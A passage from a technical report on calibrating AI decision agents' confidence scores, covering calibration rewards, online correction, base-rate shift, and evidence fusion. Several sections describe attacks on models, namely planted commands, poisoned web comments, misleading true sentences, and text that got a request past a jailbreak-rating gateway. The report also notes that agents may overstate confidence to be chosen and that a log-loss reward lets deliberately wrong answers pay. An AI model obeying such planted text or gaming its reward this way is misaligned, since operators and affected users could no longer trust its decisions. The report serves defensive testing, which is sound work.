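which is largest at $p=1$. A model whose probabilities match the evidence earns 0.52 on average, while one that always answers "intruder" earns 0.60. A confidence stated in words doesn't enter the reward at all, so training has no reason to keep it accurate. Declining to answer earns the same as a wrong answer, so a guess never costs anything.

A small change to the reward fixes this. Let $p_a$ be the model's probability for option $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model samples an option and gets the reward $c_a-p_a$, its correctness minus its stated probability. The basic method of reinforcement learning then changes the model's parameters in the direction of the reward times $\nabla \log p_a$, treating the reward as a fixed number. Since $\nabla\log p_a=\nabla p_a/p_a$, the average update is

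$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\frac{\nabla p_a}{p_a}=\sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2 .$$

The last sum is the Brier score over the options, so on average the training lowers that score, which is smallest when the probabilities are right. Antunes and colleagues give this derivation and credit the observation to an open reimplementation of Jev's training. In the intruder example, the 0/1 reward pushes $p$ upwards with a constant strength of 0.2. The new reward pushes with strength $2(0.6-p)$, which is zero at 0.6 and negative above it.

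The updates are right only on average, and each one is noisy because it depends on which option the model sampled. Antunes and colleagues therefore don't use reinforcement learning for their own models. They consider it the right tool when the only feedback is the outcome of the action taken. For example, if a clerk sends a letter to the wrong unit, the office learns that the unit was wrong but not which unit was right. When the right answer is known for every training case, a designer can minimise the Brier score directly and avoid the sampling noise.

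Experiments mostly support this advice. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) found that, for a model with 4 billion parameters, replacing ordinary supervised training with direct optimisation cut the calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points, although the objective also had extra terms. Training on sampled answers did not improve calibration. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) replaced most of the supervised training of a typed decision model with reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, and accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 71.7% on about 10,000 decisions. Keeping the supervised training but removing the Brier score from its objective raised the ECE from 0.093 to 0.104.

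Laya is trained differently. According to *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), its training adds random noise to the model's outputs and rewards the resulting probabilities using scoring rules similar to the Brier score, alongside ordinary supervised training. It is hard to tell how much such a reward adds. *Chinese Decision* (2026) used an adapted version of the method for a family of open models but trained no purely supervised versions at the two larger sizes, and it reports that the reward's contribution is unmeasured.

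### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters in both ways, on 500 examples per task. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and deciding whether a prompt is safe. The confidence score was the probability of the token that gives the final decision. The table shows accuracy, then ECE, for the largest model. OpenBookQA and XSTest were not in the training data.

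| Test set | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement, 0/1 reward | Reinforcement with calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% / 0.168 | 81.3% / 0.060 | 83.8% / 0.148 | 82.4% / 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6% / 0.072 | 91.8% / 0.043 | 94.4% / 0.049 | 95.6% / 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8% / 0.173 | 88.1% / 0.039 | 88.8% / 0.107 | 88.5% / 0.071 |
| XSTest | 83.6% / 0.155 | 86.8% / 0.068 | 86.2% / 0.135 | 88.7% / 0.064 |

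Reinforcement training usually produced a more accurate but less well calibrated model than supervised training. It lowered the ECE somewhat, but only because accuracy rose while confidence stayed close to 1. The ECE on OpenBookQA looks good because the model is right 94% of the time, so it is nearly calibrated even though its confidence is always close to 1.

The models were overconfident before the training started. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from the untrained models, and in at least 94% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only make some of a model's own outputs more likely, and these models produced hardly any cautious ones. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the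 new decision again had a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly the written reasoning points to an answer, and is little evidence of whether the reasoning is right. The supervised models answered without any reasoning, so some of their better calibration may come from that rather than from the training method.

The last column shows the researchers' remedy, an extra training term that applies only to the decision token. When the answer is right, the term pushes the token's probability towards 1, and when it is wrong, towards an even split between the options. This helps, but the term is not smallest at the true probability. With two options and an answer that is right 60% of the time, it is smallest when the token's probability is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$.

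### Calibration rewards for verbal confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the stated confidence into the reward. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, reasons about its uncertainty and states a confidence $p$. With $Y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = Y-(p-Y)^2 .$$

A right answer given with confidence 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. If the model states confidence $p$ and its answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is $q^2-(p-q)^2$. For any given answer, this is largest when $p=q$, where it equals $q^2$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

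If the squared term were replaced by the logarithmic penalty common in supervised training, a deliberately wrong answer could earn more than a real attempt. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.5, would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with a confidence of zero would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loophole. The squared (Brier) penalty closes it because it can never exceed 1.

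Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table also includes a separate classifier, a second model of the same size that learned to predict whether the first model's answer was correct. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six other datasets, average |
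|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| 0/1 reward | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| 0/1 reward, separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy, and unlike temperature scaling, it improved the ranking, from chance to 0.69. Most of the gain came from the reward. Just prompting the model trained on the 0/1 reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

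Isha Puri, one of the lead researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that ordinary reinforcement training "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports that for the six unfamiliar datasets, but on HotpotQA itself the ECE fell, as it did in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues. RLCR's lead over the classifier in the table did not hold when the researchers trained on mathematics instead. Both then had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, and the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still too high for an agent that acts alone.

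### Correcting the score while the agent works

A correction fitted once goes out of date. An online correction changes after every outcome. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, has a coordinating program that receives answers from several models, each with a stated confidence, and has to choose one. MARGIN divides the scale into three equal bands. For each model and band it keeps two running averages, the accuracy $\hat a$ and the stated confidence $\bar c$. When a model states confidence $c$ and the outcome $o$ (1 or 0) becomes known, the updates are

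$$\hat a \leftarrow 0.96\,\hat a+0.04\,o, \qquad \bar c \leftarrow 0.96\,\bar c+0.04\,c .$$

MARGIN multiplies the next score in that band by $\hat a/\bar c$ and caps the result at 1. If a model has been right 60% of the time with an average score of 0.90, the factor is 0.67 and a new score of 0.90 becomes 0.60. Both averages start at the middle of the band, so the first factor is 1. In the top band they start at 0.833, and one wrong answer scored at 0.95 moves $\hat a$ to 0.800 and $\bar c$ to 0.838. The next score of 0.95 becomes 0.91. While a band has few outcomes, MARGIN blends its factor with the model's overall factor, giving the band's factor a weight of $n/(n+100)$ after $n$ outcomes.

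Armstrong proves that reacting more strongly to failures than to successes biases the estimate. If failures count twice as much, the running average for a model that is right 90% of the time settles at about 82%.

In the main experiment, nine models worked through one set of tasks and then another, with the corrections carried over. When they moved from simple programming problems (HumanEval) to the hard part of BigCodeBench, the raw scores had an ECE of 0.668. MARGIN reduced it to 0.130, and online Platt scaling, which also updates after every outcome, reduced it to 0.153. When the models moved from science questions to harder business questions, the raw ECE was 0.187. MARGIN reduced it to 0.029 and online Platt scaling to 0.032, a difference too small to be conclusive.

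Three other methods did far worse on the programming tasks, with an ECE between 0.41 and 0.44, probably because they average each model's last 200 outcomes. The new workload had only 144 tasks, so old results never dropped out of the average completely. MARGIN's memory is roughly 25 outcomes per band, and when Armstrong extended it to about 200, MARGIN's ECE rose to 0.47. But a short memory also makes the estimates noisier. MARGIN was also worse than four of the five alternatives when every method started on BigCodeBench with no history.

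Each model gets its own correction factor, so the correction can change which model's answer ranks highest. Armstrong compared pairs of answers to the same BigCodeBench task, one right and one wrong, from a pool of 18 models. The right answer had the higher raw confidence in only 42% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is worse than chance. After correction, this rose to 63%, and the coordinator chose a correct program on 28% of tasks, up from 14%.

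All these results depend on feedback about every answer, including the ones the coordinator didn't choose. That is easy to get for programs, because a computer can test them all. Armstrong also tried giving feedback only on the model with the highest corrected confidence. After the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, MARGIN's ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.47.

The security agent would probably be in this worse position. Analysts investigate the machines it isolates or hands over, but they rarely look at a machine it scored 0.05 and left alone. If the operator records all those unexamined machines as healthy, missed intrusions count as correct decisions and make the low scores look accurate. Inspecting a random sample of these machines would give unbiased outcomes. Armstrong suggests such periodic checks but hasn't tested them. The experiments also involved single answers rather than long tasks,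 whose outcomes may take weeks to arrive.

### When the base rate changes

Every method in this section assumes that future cases will resemble the past cases used to make the correction. This assumption can fail even if no attacker is trying to mislead the agent, and the agent and its evidence work exactly as before.

Suppose the security agent examines 1,000 machines that staff have reported as suspicious, and 200 of them are compromised. A pattern in the logs appears on 90% of the compromised machines and 2.5% of the healthy ones, so 180 compromised machines and 20 healthy ones have it. The agent gives each of the 200 machines with the pattern a score of 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated. The company then encourages staff to report anything odd, and they report many more healthy machines. Only 20 of the next 1,000 reported machines are compromised. The pattern appears at the same rates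 as before, but now on 18 compromised machines and 24 or 25 healthy ones. The correct score is now 0.42, and an agent that still uses 0.9 will isolate more healthy machines than compromised ones.

An operator who knows the new base rate can correct the scores by shifting their log-odds. The odds that a reported machine is compromised have fallen from 1:4 (200 compromised machines against 800 healthy ones) to 1:49 (20 against 980), so the log-odds of every score should drop by $\ln(49/4)=2.51$. For a score of 0.9, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to −0.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42. Antunes and colleagues make the same kind of shift when the share of letters that belong to no unit differs between training and use. The correction is valid only if the evidence looks the same as before within both the compromised group and the healthy group. The backup program in the earlier example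 violated that condition by changing how healthy machines behave.

Usually nobody knows the new base rate, so the operator has to wait for outcomes. With MARGIN's memory, outcomes from before the change still carry 36% of the weight after 25 new ones in the band and 13% after 50. Only about 42 machines in each 1,000 reports now show the pattern, so the agent would work through about 400 reports before the weight of the old outcomes fell to half, and nearly 1,200 before it fell to 13%.

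## Testing the score against an attacker

An operator has to stage an attack and measure the result to learn how a confidence score behaves under manipulation, because calibrating the score against past outcomes doesn't show this. The procedure has five steps.

1. State what the attacker can touch and see. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, separate an attacker who writes part of the text that a model judges from one who can also edit the descriptions of the permitted answers. Both see the returned probabilities and can try many times.
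2. Fix the questions and the correct answers in advance. Every manipulated case must keep the correct answer of the original.
3. Measure clean behaviour, and send the same requests more than once.
4. Measure the same cases again under manipulation.
5. Report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and the share of confident errors together.

The second step takes the most care. An edit that adds a relevant fact can change the right answer, and a model that changes its answer accordingly has made no mistake. When Hu and colleagues added misleading answer options to their questions, the attack at first seemed to work 38.4% of the time. After they removed the edits that had changed the right answer, the success rate was 8.3%.

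Repeated clean requests show how often a model changes its answer with no attacker involved. Jev, the typed decision model described earlier, gave a wrong answer to 4 of 2,388 repeated clean requests (0.17%). The other eleven models in the test had rates between 0% and 0.27%. If a model's answers varied more, a test without this baseline could count ordinary variation as successful attacks.

The four numbers in the last step should be read together because each can look harmless alone. Suppose an attack cuts an agent's accuracy from 95% to 50%. If its confidence also falls to 50%, the ECE can stay at zero and a threshold of 0.9 will catch the errors, but the agent stops acting altogether. If its confidence stays at 95%, the ECE is 0.45 and the agent acts on its mistakes.

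### Four harms

An attacker can do damage through a score in four ways. The examples in the table use the security agent with a threshold of 0.9.

| Harm | Without the attack | With the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer held with high confidence | "compromised", 0.95 | "healthy", 0.96 | The intruder keeps the machine |
| A right answer whose confidence collapses | "compromised", 0.95 | "compromised", 0.55 | The intruder spreads until an analyst has time |
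| A score changed while the answer stays | "compromised" (wrong), 0.80 | "compromised" (wrong), 0.93 | The agent isolates a healthy machine |
| A flood of cases sent to people | 30 cases a day | 600 cases a day | Analysts can't read them all |

A test that records only whether the answer changed will find confident wrong answers but miss everything else in the table. To detect a collapse in confidence, the tester has to compare the scores for the same case with and without the attack. The tester can detect the flood only by multiplying the share of cases below the threshold by the number of cases the attacker can reach, and comparing the result with the number of cases the analysts can handle.

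Raising the score of an answer that was already wrong is the easiest harm to overlook, because most researchers attack only cases the model gets right. This makes sense for counting how many correct decisions an attack can change, but an attacker who wants a healthy machine isolated would look for one that the agent already rates as possibly compromised.

### Lowering verbal confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 questions from each of three datasets. They obtained the confidence in four ways, from asking for a single number to averaging over several reasoned answers. In the main comparison, the attacker could make small changes meant to preserve the question's meaning and see the resulting confidence.

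Two of the attacks, which changed individual words, lowered mean confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 percentage points. Confidence fell on only 29% and 43% of the questions, but where it fell, the drop averaged about 18 points. A drop of that size would take a score from 0.95 to 0.77, which might not worry a person reading the answer but would stop an agent that acts only above 0.9. The attacks also changed 22% and 42% of the answers that had been right.

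The effect of an attack depends heavily on which text the attacker can change. Word-level changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, lowered confidence by 11.2 points, while the same kind of change to the question alone lowered it by about 5 points under the same two ways of asking. Changing the system prompt also affects every later user, including honest ones.

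Obadinma and Zhu also looked for a fixed piece of text that would lower confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the text they found lowered confidence by 10.3 points on average, while random words lowered it by only 0.3, so the attack did cause the drop. The attack also changed 56% of the right answers, but random words changed 45%, so most of those changes probably reflect the model's instability rather than the attacker's choice of words.

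In smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, the drops were 4 to 7 points. Obadinma and Zhu report that common defences were largely ineffective or made matters worse. All these models are now old. The attacks only tried to lower confidence, so the study doesn't show how easily someone could raise it.

### Jev behind a threshold

*JevAdvBench* has 862 questions that a web service might ask a typed decision model, such as where to send a support ticket or whether to remove a post. Hu and colleagues attacked them with twelve methods. Nine changed only the text being judged, and three changed the permitted answers. The attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. At least one method worked on 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly.

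Manipulation changed far more decisions than rewording or reordering did. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 8.0% of the decisions, and reordering the options changed 2.4%. A planted command changed 92.0%. An unsound argument for a wrong answer, with no command in it, changed 77.2%, and a third party's opinion alone changed 57.5%. Defences that look for planted commands were not designed for arguments, so a good result on a test of planted commands is weak evidence that an agent can resist unsound arguments.

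Operators most want to know how many of these wrong decisions would get past a threshold. Hu and colleagues measured this on questions with several options or a rating scale, keeping only those the model had answered correctly and with a score above the threshold when nobody was interfering. At a threshold of 0.8, when Jev answered these questions again without interference, 99.4% of its answers stayed above the threshold and none was wrong. In the table, the share of wrong automatic actions is the share of answers still above the threshold multiplied by the share of those that are wrong.

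| Model and attack | Threshold | Still automatic | Wrong among those | Wrong automatic actions | Sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, all methods | 0.8 | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% | 41.3% |
| Jev, all methods | 0.99 | 37.7% | 7.9% | 3.0% | 62.3% |
| Jev, unsound argument | 0.8 | 33.3% | 81.6% | 27.2% | 66.7% |
| Jev, planted command | 0.8 | 42.1% | 98.1% | 41.3% | 57.9% |
| Decider-4B, all methods | 0.8 | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% | 21.5% |
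| Kev-4B, all methods | 0.8 | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 49.0% |

The 13.8% average includes methods that a competent attacker wouldn't use, such as reordering the options. An attacker who used only the planted command would cause a wrong automatic action in 41% of attacked requests. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts the average to 3%, but people then have to handle 62% of the cases that Jev would otherwise have settled correctly by itself.

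Two small open models, Decider-4B and Kev-4B, fail in opposite ways. Decider-4B's confidence stays high, and it acts wrongly on a third of the attacked requests. Kev-4B's confidence mostly drops, which is safer in each case but sends about half of the attacked requests to people. An attacker able to submit 1,000 requests a day could therefore give staff roughly 490 extra cases daily. The better choice depends on how many people are available to review cases and how harmful a wrong action would be.

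Jev's separate confidence value reflects how concentrated the probabilities are on a few answers, not whether the answer is correct, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden Risks of Jev*. A text that leads Jev to put most of the probability on the wrong option will therefore produce a high value, which is one reason the threshold lets errors through.

Hu and colleagues also tried one attack on a working service. Agentgateway, an open-source program that passes users' requests to a language model, can use Jev to rate each request from 0 to 3 for attempts to make the model drop its rules. The gateway rejects anything rated 2 or higher. One such request got an average rating of 2.5, and the gateway rejected it each time. With added text, its average rating fell to 1.8 and it passed in all three trials. A fairly small change in the score was enough to change what the service did, since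 1.8 is still closest to 2, the second-highest level. The researchers had screened many versions to find this one, so the result shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

The calibration training described in the last section doesn't seem to protect against any of this. Two open models differed only in that one had an added stage of this training, and the attacks changed 45.7% of each model's correct decisions. In another pair, the version with added reasoning and reinforcement learning did 2.6 points worse because it followed planted commands more often. That version reasons only when its top probability is below 0.6, so an attack that makes it confidently wrong from the start also prevents it from reasoning.

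### Poisoned web evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, measured all four numbers from the procedure on the same tasks. They built 1,440 simple web pages, each with some figures, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons. The model had to do arithmetic with the figures and click the button with the right answer. The attacker controlled only the comment, which gave either a false result for the calculation or a false account of what the figures meant. The figures stayed on the page, so the right answer never changed.

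Each cell gives accuracy, mean confidence and ECE. In the cells for results under attack, the last number is the share of confident errors. Of the tasks the model got right on the clean page, this is the share it got wrong under attack with a confidence of at least 0.8. Luna Decisions is OpenAI's fast decision model, and Decision-1 is Microsoft's.

| Model | Clean page | False result | False meaning |
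|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% / 0.02 | 36.8% / 83.4% / 0.47 / 46% | 36.6% / 76.0% / 0.41 / 43% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% / 0.02 | 80.5% / 86.5% / 0.07 / 8% | 27.2% / 79.9% / 0.53 / 50% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% / 76.6% / 0.03 | 33.8% / 79.4% / 0.46 / 37% | 45.0% / 54.8% / 0.12 / 8% |
| Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% / 0.03 | 43.0% / 89.3% / 0.47 / 46% | 40.4% / 79.0% / 0.39 / 40% |

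All four models are well calibrated on clean pages, but an operator can infer almost nothing from this about their calibration on poisoned pages. When the comment gave the figures a false meaning, Jev 1.13 was right 36.6% of the time with a mean confidence of 76%. Luna Decisions was nearly as inaccurate, but its confidence fell along with its accuracy, so a confidence threshold would have caught most of its errors.

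Testing a single attack can be misleading. Jev 1.14 resists false results far better than version 1.13 but does worse with false meanings, so a tester who tried only false results might have called the problem solved.

Comments that gave a false result succeeded more often on hard calculations, while comments that gave a false meaning succeeded more often on easy ones. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that a model relies on a ready-made result when it can't do the calculation itself. A false meaning works only if the model can calculate correctly from the wrong premises. If that is right, a more capable model could be easier to mislead with false meanings.

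A stricter threshold can raise the share of actions that are wrong. With false meanings and a threshold of 0.8, Jev 1.13 would have acted on 700 of the 1,440 tasks and been wrong on 586 of them, or 84%. At 0.95, it would have acted on 350 and been wrong on 317, or 91%. The number of wrong actions falls, but the number of right ones falls by a larger proportion, because an attack that fails to change the answer usually still lowers the model's confidence in it. The probability of the right button fell in 97% of the tasks that Jev 1.13 had got right on the clean page.

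These counts also show why no correction fitted in advance can settle the matter. On clean pages, the threshold of 0.8 let through 1,251 decisions, 9 of them wrong. The error rate among automatic actions therefore depends on how many pages carry a false comment:

| Share of pages with a false meaning | Wrong among automatic actions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 30.5% |
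| All | 83.7% |

In the last section, the base rate of compromised machines changed by accident, and the operator could wait for outcomes and adjust. Here the attacker sets the rate and can keep it low until the operator has some trust in the score.

Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore all outside text cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 62% to 10%, with little effect on clean accuracy. But this is only possible when the task doesn't need outside text, and a security agent gets most of its evidence from outside sources. Telling the model to weigh the comment cautiously against the figures lowered the success rate of false results from 62% to 44%, but raised that of false meanings from 61% to 67%.

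A little reasoning helped much more. GPT-6 Luna, a general model built on the same base as Luna Decisions, answered 95.8% of the poisoned tasks correctly after an average of fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, compared with 38.5% for Luna Decisions. The mean response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds, which is still easily fast enough for a security agent deciding whether to isolate a machine. But about half of the improvement came from using the general model instead of the decision model, since GPT-6 Luna got 68.8% with its reasoning switched off. The comparison covered only 48 tasks, all of them arithmetic that a few written steps can check.

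### True statements that mislead

Both kinds of comment in that experiment were false, so a system could in principle have rejected them by checking every claim against the figures. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead gave models one added sentence that was meant to be true and supported by the evidence they already had.

In one case, an agent correctly judged a program function vulnerable because it allowed HTML injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a web page. An analyst then noted that the function writes to memory within bounds, but gave no verdict. The agent changed its answer to "safe" with a confidence of 0.98, although the injection flaw was still there.

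The mistake is in the step from the note to the verdict. Let $V$ mean that the function is vulnerable, $E$ the original evidence and $S$ the added statement. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{\Pr(V\mid E,S)}{\Pr(\text{not }V\mid E,S)}=\frac{\Pr(V\mid E)}{\Pr(\text{not }V\mid E)}\times\frac{\Pr(S\mid E,V)}{\Pr(S\mid E,\text{not }V)} .$$

If the evidence already implies the statement, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, and the score shouldn't change. Suppose the agent began with a confidence of 0.9 that the function was vulnerable. To end with a confidence of 0.98 that it was safe, the agent had to treat the note as 441 times more likely for a safe function than for a vulnerable one.

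A fact check would miss the problem because the evidence supports the statement, which is also why the statement adds nothing. To catch the problem, a checker would have to decide whether the statement is relevant to the verdict, and that takes much the same judgment the agent just got wrong.

The experiment tested eighteen models on 1,000 questions about medical studies and 1,000 program functions, half of which were vulnerable. When a model first answered a case correctly, the attacker could try up to ten sentences, one at a time. At least one sentence overturned the correct answer in an average of 54.9% of these cases for commercial models and 80.0% for open-weight models. GPT-5.6-terra had the highest accuracy on the medical questions without the attack, but the attack still overturned 47.6% of its correct answers there. For GPT-5.6-luna the figure was 59.6%, and the model stated at least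 80% confidence in every wrong answer that replaced a correct one.

Hu, Sun and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-luna check the sentences that had misled it. In 83% of the medical cases and 91% of the code cases, it both accepted the sentence as supported and failed to pick it out as the planted one. It also raised a false alarm on 26% of the untouched medical cases. These figures probably overstate how often checking fails in general, because the same model wrote the sentences, was misled by them and then judged them. The judge also found invented facts in 12% of the successful medical sentences, so not all were strictly true.

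Asking other agents for a second opinion didn't help either. Three models debated cases that all of them had answered correctly before the attack changed one model's answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the team's decision before the debate was right half the time. The debate overturned 23.7% of the right decisions and corrected 4.7% of the wrong ones, which raised the error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%. All three agents had read the same misleading sentence, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

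### Selected cases, adaptive attackers and newer models

The percentages in this section are shares of selected cases. *JevAdvBench* and *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* count only cases that the model first got right, and the threshold results also require it to have been confident. This is the right way to measure how fragile good decisions are, but it doesn't show how often a deployed agent will go wrong. The answers counted as correct are also somewhat uncertain. For 586 of the 862 questions in *JevAdvBench*, the reference answer is Jev's own stable answer, although three other models that labelled the questions blind agreed almost every time. For most of the edits, language models judged whether the right answer had stayed the same. If every edit they rejected counts as a failed attack, the success rate falls from 46.3% to 32.3%.

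The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. In a sample from *JevAdvBench*, one attempt changed 13.1% of the decisions, and repeated attempts with feedback from Jev changed 43.2%. An operator can limit how often an outsider may submit nearly the same case, and a test should report the success rate at that limit. The limit won't remove the risk, because some attacks need no feedback. GPT-5.6-terra still lost 26.8% of its correct medical answers when the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing any response.

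Attackers can also adapt to a defence, and neither *JevAdvBench* nor *Too Fast to Doubt?* tests this. *JevAdvBench* includes no defence against arguments. Li, Wu and colleagues settled on their false comments before they tried the protective instructions, so the drop from 62% to 10% shows that the instruction works against those comments. An attacker who knew about the instruction might do better. Likewise, if an operator chose a threshold after looking at recorded attacks, an attacker who knew about it might get past it. A fair test must let the attackers start again with the defence in place.

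It is also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current models, because none of these studies tested them. Greater size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, the 32-billion-parameter versions of two open model families answered more medical questions correctly than the 14-billion-parameter versions, but they were not meaningfully harder to mislead. Reasoning helped GPT-6 Luna greatly on arithmetic, but on the medical questions all five reasoning models were easier to mislead than their non-reasoning counterparts. Writing out a calculation can expose a false figure, whereas a chain of reasoning may carry a misleading emphasis through to the answer.

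All these tests concern single decisions. On a long task, an agent reads many pages and records, and a planted statement that changes one early step may also change which evidence the agent looks at next. The agent could then have more chances to notice the mistake, or it could collect only records that fit it. For now, the safest course is to repeat the whole procedure on complete tasks, with the agent using its own tools and the attacker having the access an outsider would really have.

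## Combining several sources of evidence into one score

Most of the attacks in the last section needed access only to the text that the model was judging. A designer can make the attacker's job harder by basing the score on several evidence streams. Suppose the security agent uses login records from a central server, readings from a network sensor, and reports from monitoring software on the machine itself. An intruder who controls the machine can make the monitoring software report nothing wrong, but the other two streams will still show the intrusion unless the intruder corrupts them too. If the intruder has a 10% chance of corrupting each stream and the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.1%, but it is closer to 10% if one administrator's password opens all three systems.

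The agent then has to combine several scores into one. "Multi-stream confidence fusion" is a fair description of this step, though not a standard name. The products and papers below use the terms "confidence engine", "security-aware sensor fusion" or "conflict-aware verification".

### Composite scores in use

Some products compute confidence by adding points. *Confidence Scoring*, the documentation of the security alert triage tool Triage Warden, describes an agent that starts at 0.5 and adds a fixed amount for each indicator. In the worked example, an email fails two sender checks, SPF and DKIM (0.15 each), and comes from a domain less than a week old (0.2). Its link resembles known phishing links (0.25) and is flagged by VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many virus scanners (0.2). The agent adds another 0.2 because there are five indicators. The total is 1.65, although the documentation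 prints it as 1.0, and a cap reduces the score to 0.99. An example policy automatically quarantines malicious emails at a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

Adding points for the number of indicators counts the same evidence twice. It also ignores how strong each indicator is and whether several have the same cause. For example, a mailing list that forwards and edits a legitimate message can make it fail both SPF and DKIM. The two failures and the bonus for having two indicators bring the score to exactly 0.9, which is enough to quarantine the email if the agent has also classified it as malicious.

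Weak indicators can distort the score even more. According to the documentation, each "suspicious pattern" adds 0.1 and having six or more indicators adds 0.3, so six such patterns reach the cap of 0.99. Suppose each pattern is only 1.2 times as common in malicious emails as in harmless ones. Even if the patterns are independent, six of them should raise a probability of 0.5 to just 0.75. Someone could therefore get a competitor's emails quarantined just by triggering many trivial warnings.

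Triage Warden states that about 90% of verdicts scored 0.9 should be correct and recommends tracking this, but reports no measured results. Addition alone does not calibrate the scores, so the operator would have to check them against outcomes and correct them.

Layerup's *Confidence Engine* describes a more elaborate composite score for insurance underwriting. The agent separately scores the coverage of its written rules, the legibility of the documents, their consistency with one another, the language model's own uncertainty, and agreement with outside databases. It then takes a weighted combination of these scores and subtracts penalties for specific problems. In the example settings, the agent can issue a recommendation without mandatory review if the final score is at least 90 out of 100, and cases scoring below 75 go to a senior underwriter.

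A weighted average lets strong sub-scores hide a weak one. With equal weights and no penalties, four sub-scores of 100 and one of 55 average 91. Layerup guards against the worst form of this by escalating any case in which the agent can't evaluate an important fact at all, whatever the score. The company also increases the penalty when problems are related, for example when a badly scanned income document also conflicts with another document. The larger penalty is statistically questionable, because the bad scan may have caused the conflict. But it errs towards human review, which the company considers the safer mistake.

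Other systems let each source set its own weight. In OZ's *Multi-source observation with confidence*, a maker's guide to combining cameras, scanners and customer records, every observation has a stated confidence, and observations with higher confidence have more influence on the combined value. This works if the stated confidences are honest and calibrated. A source that always states 1.0 gets the most influence, however accurate it is. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if a coordinator gives work to the most confident agent, a language-model agent that benefits from being chosen may report more confidence than it has.

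### Adding log-odds

For independent streams, probability theory gives an exact rule. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the machine is compromised before the agent looks at any evidence. By Bayes' rule, each stream multiplies the odds by a factor: how much more likely its evidence is on a compromised machine than on a healthy one. If stream $i$ alone justifies a calibrated score $c_i$, its factor is the odds of $c_i$ divided by the odds of $\pi$. The factors of independent streams multiply, so their logarithms add. With $\ell(p)$ for the log-odds of a probability $p$,

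$$\ell(c)=\ell(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell(c_i)-\ell(\pi)\big).$$

If the prior is 0.5, its log-odds are zero and drop out. Three streams at 0.8 each have odds of 4 to 1. Multiplied together, these give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985. Averaging would give 0.8, which doesn't account for the agreement among three separate sources.

The prior matters because every $c_i$ already includes it. Suppose 20% of the machines that staff report are compromised, and three streams each give a score of 0.5. Each stream has raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4. Three independent factors of 4 raise the odds to 16:1, so the correct score is 0.94. Averaging the scores or adding their raw log-odds would give 0.5.

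The rule also magnifies any miscalibration in the streams. If three streams each score 0.9 but should score 0.7, the fused score is 0.999 instead of 0.93. An operator should correct each stream against outcomes before fusing them, then check the fused score against outcomes too.

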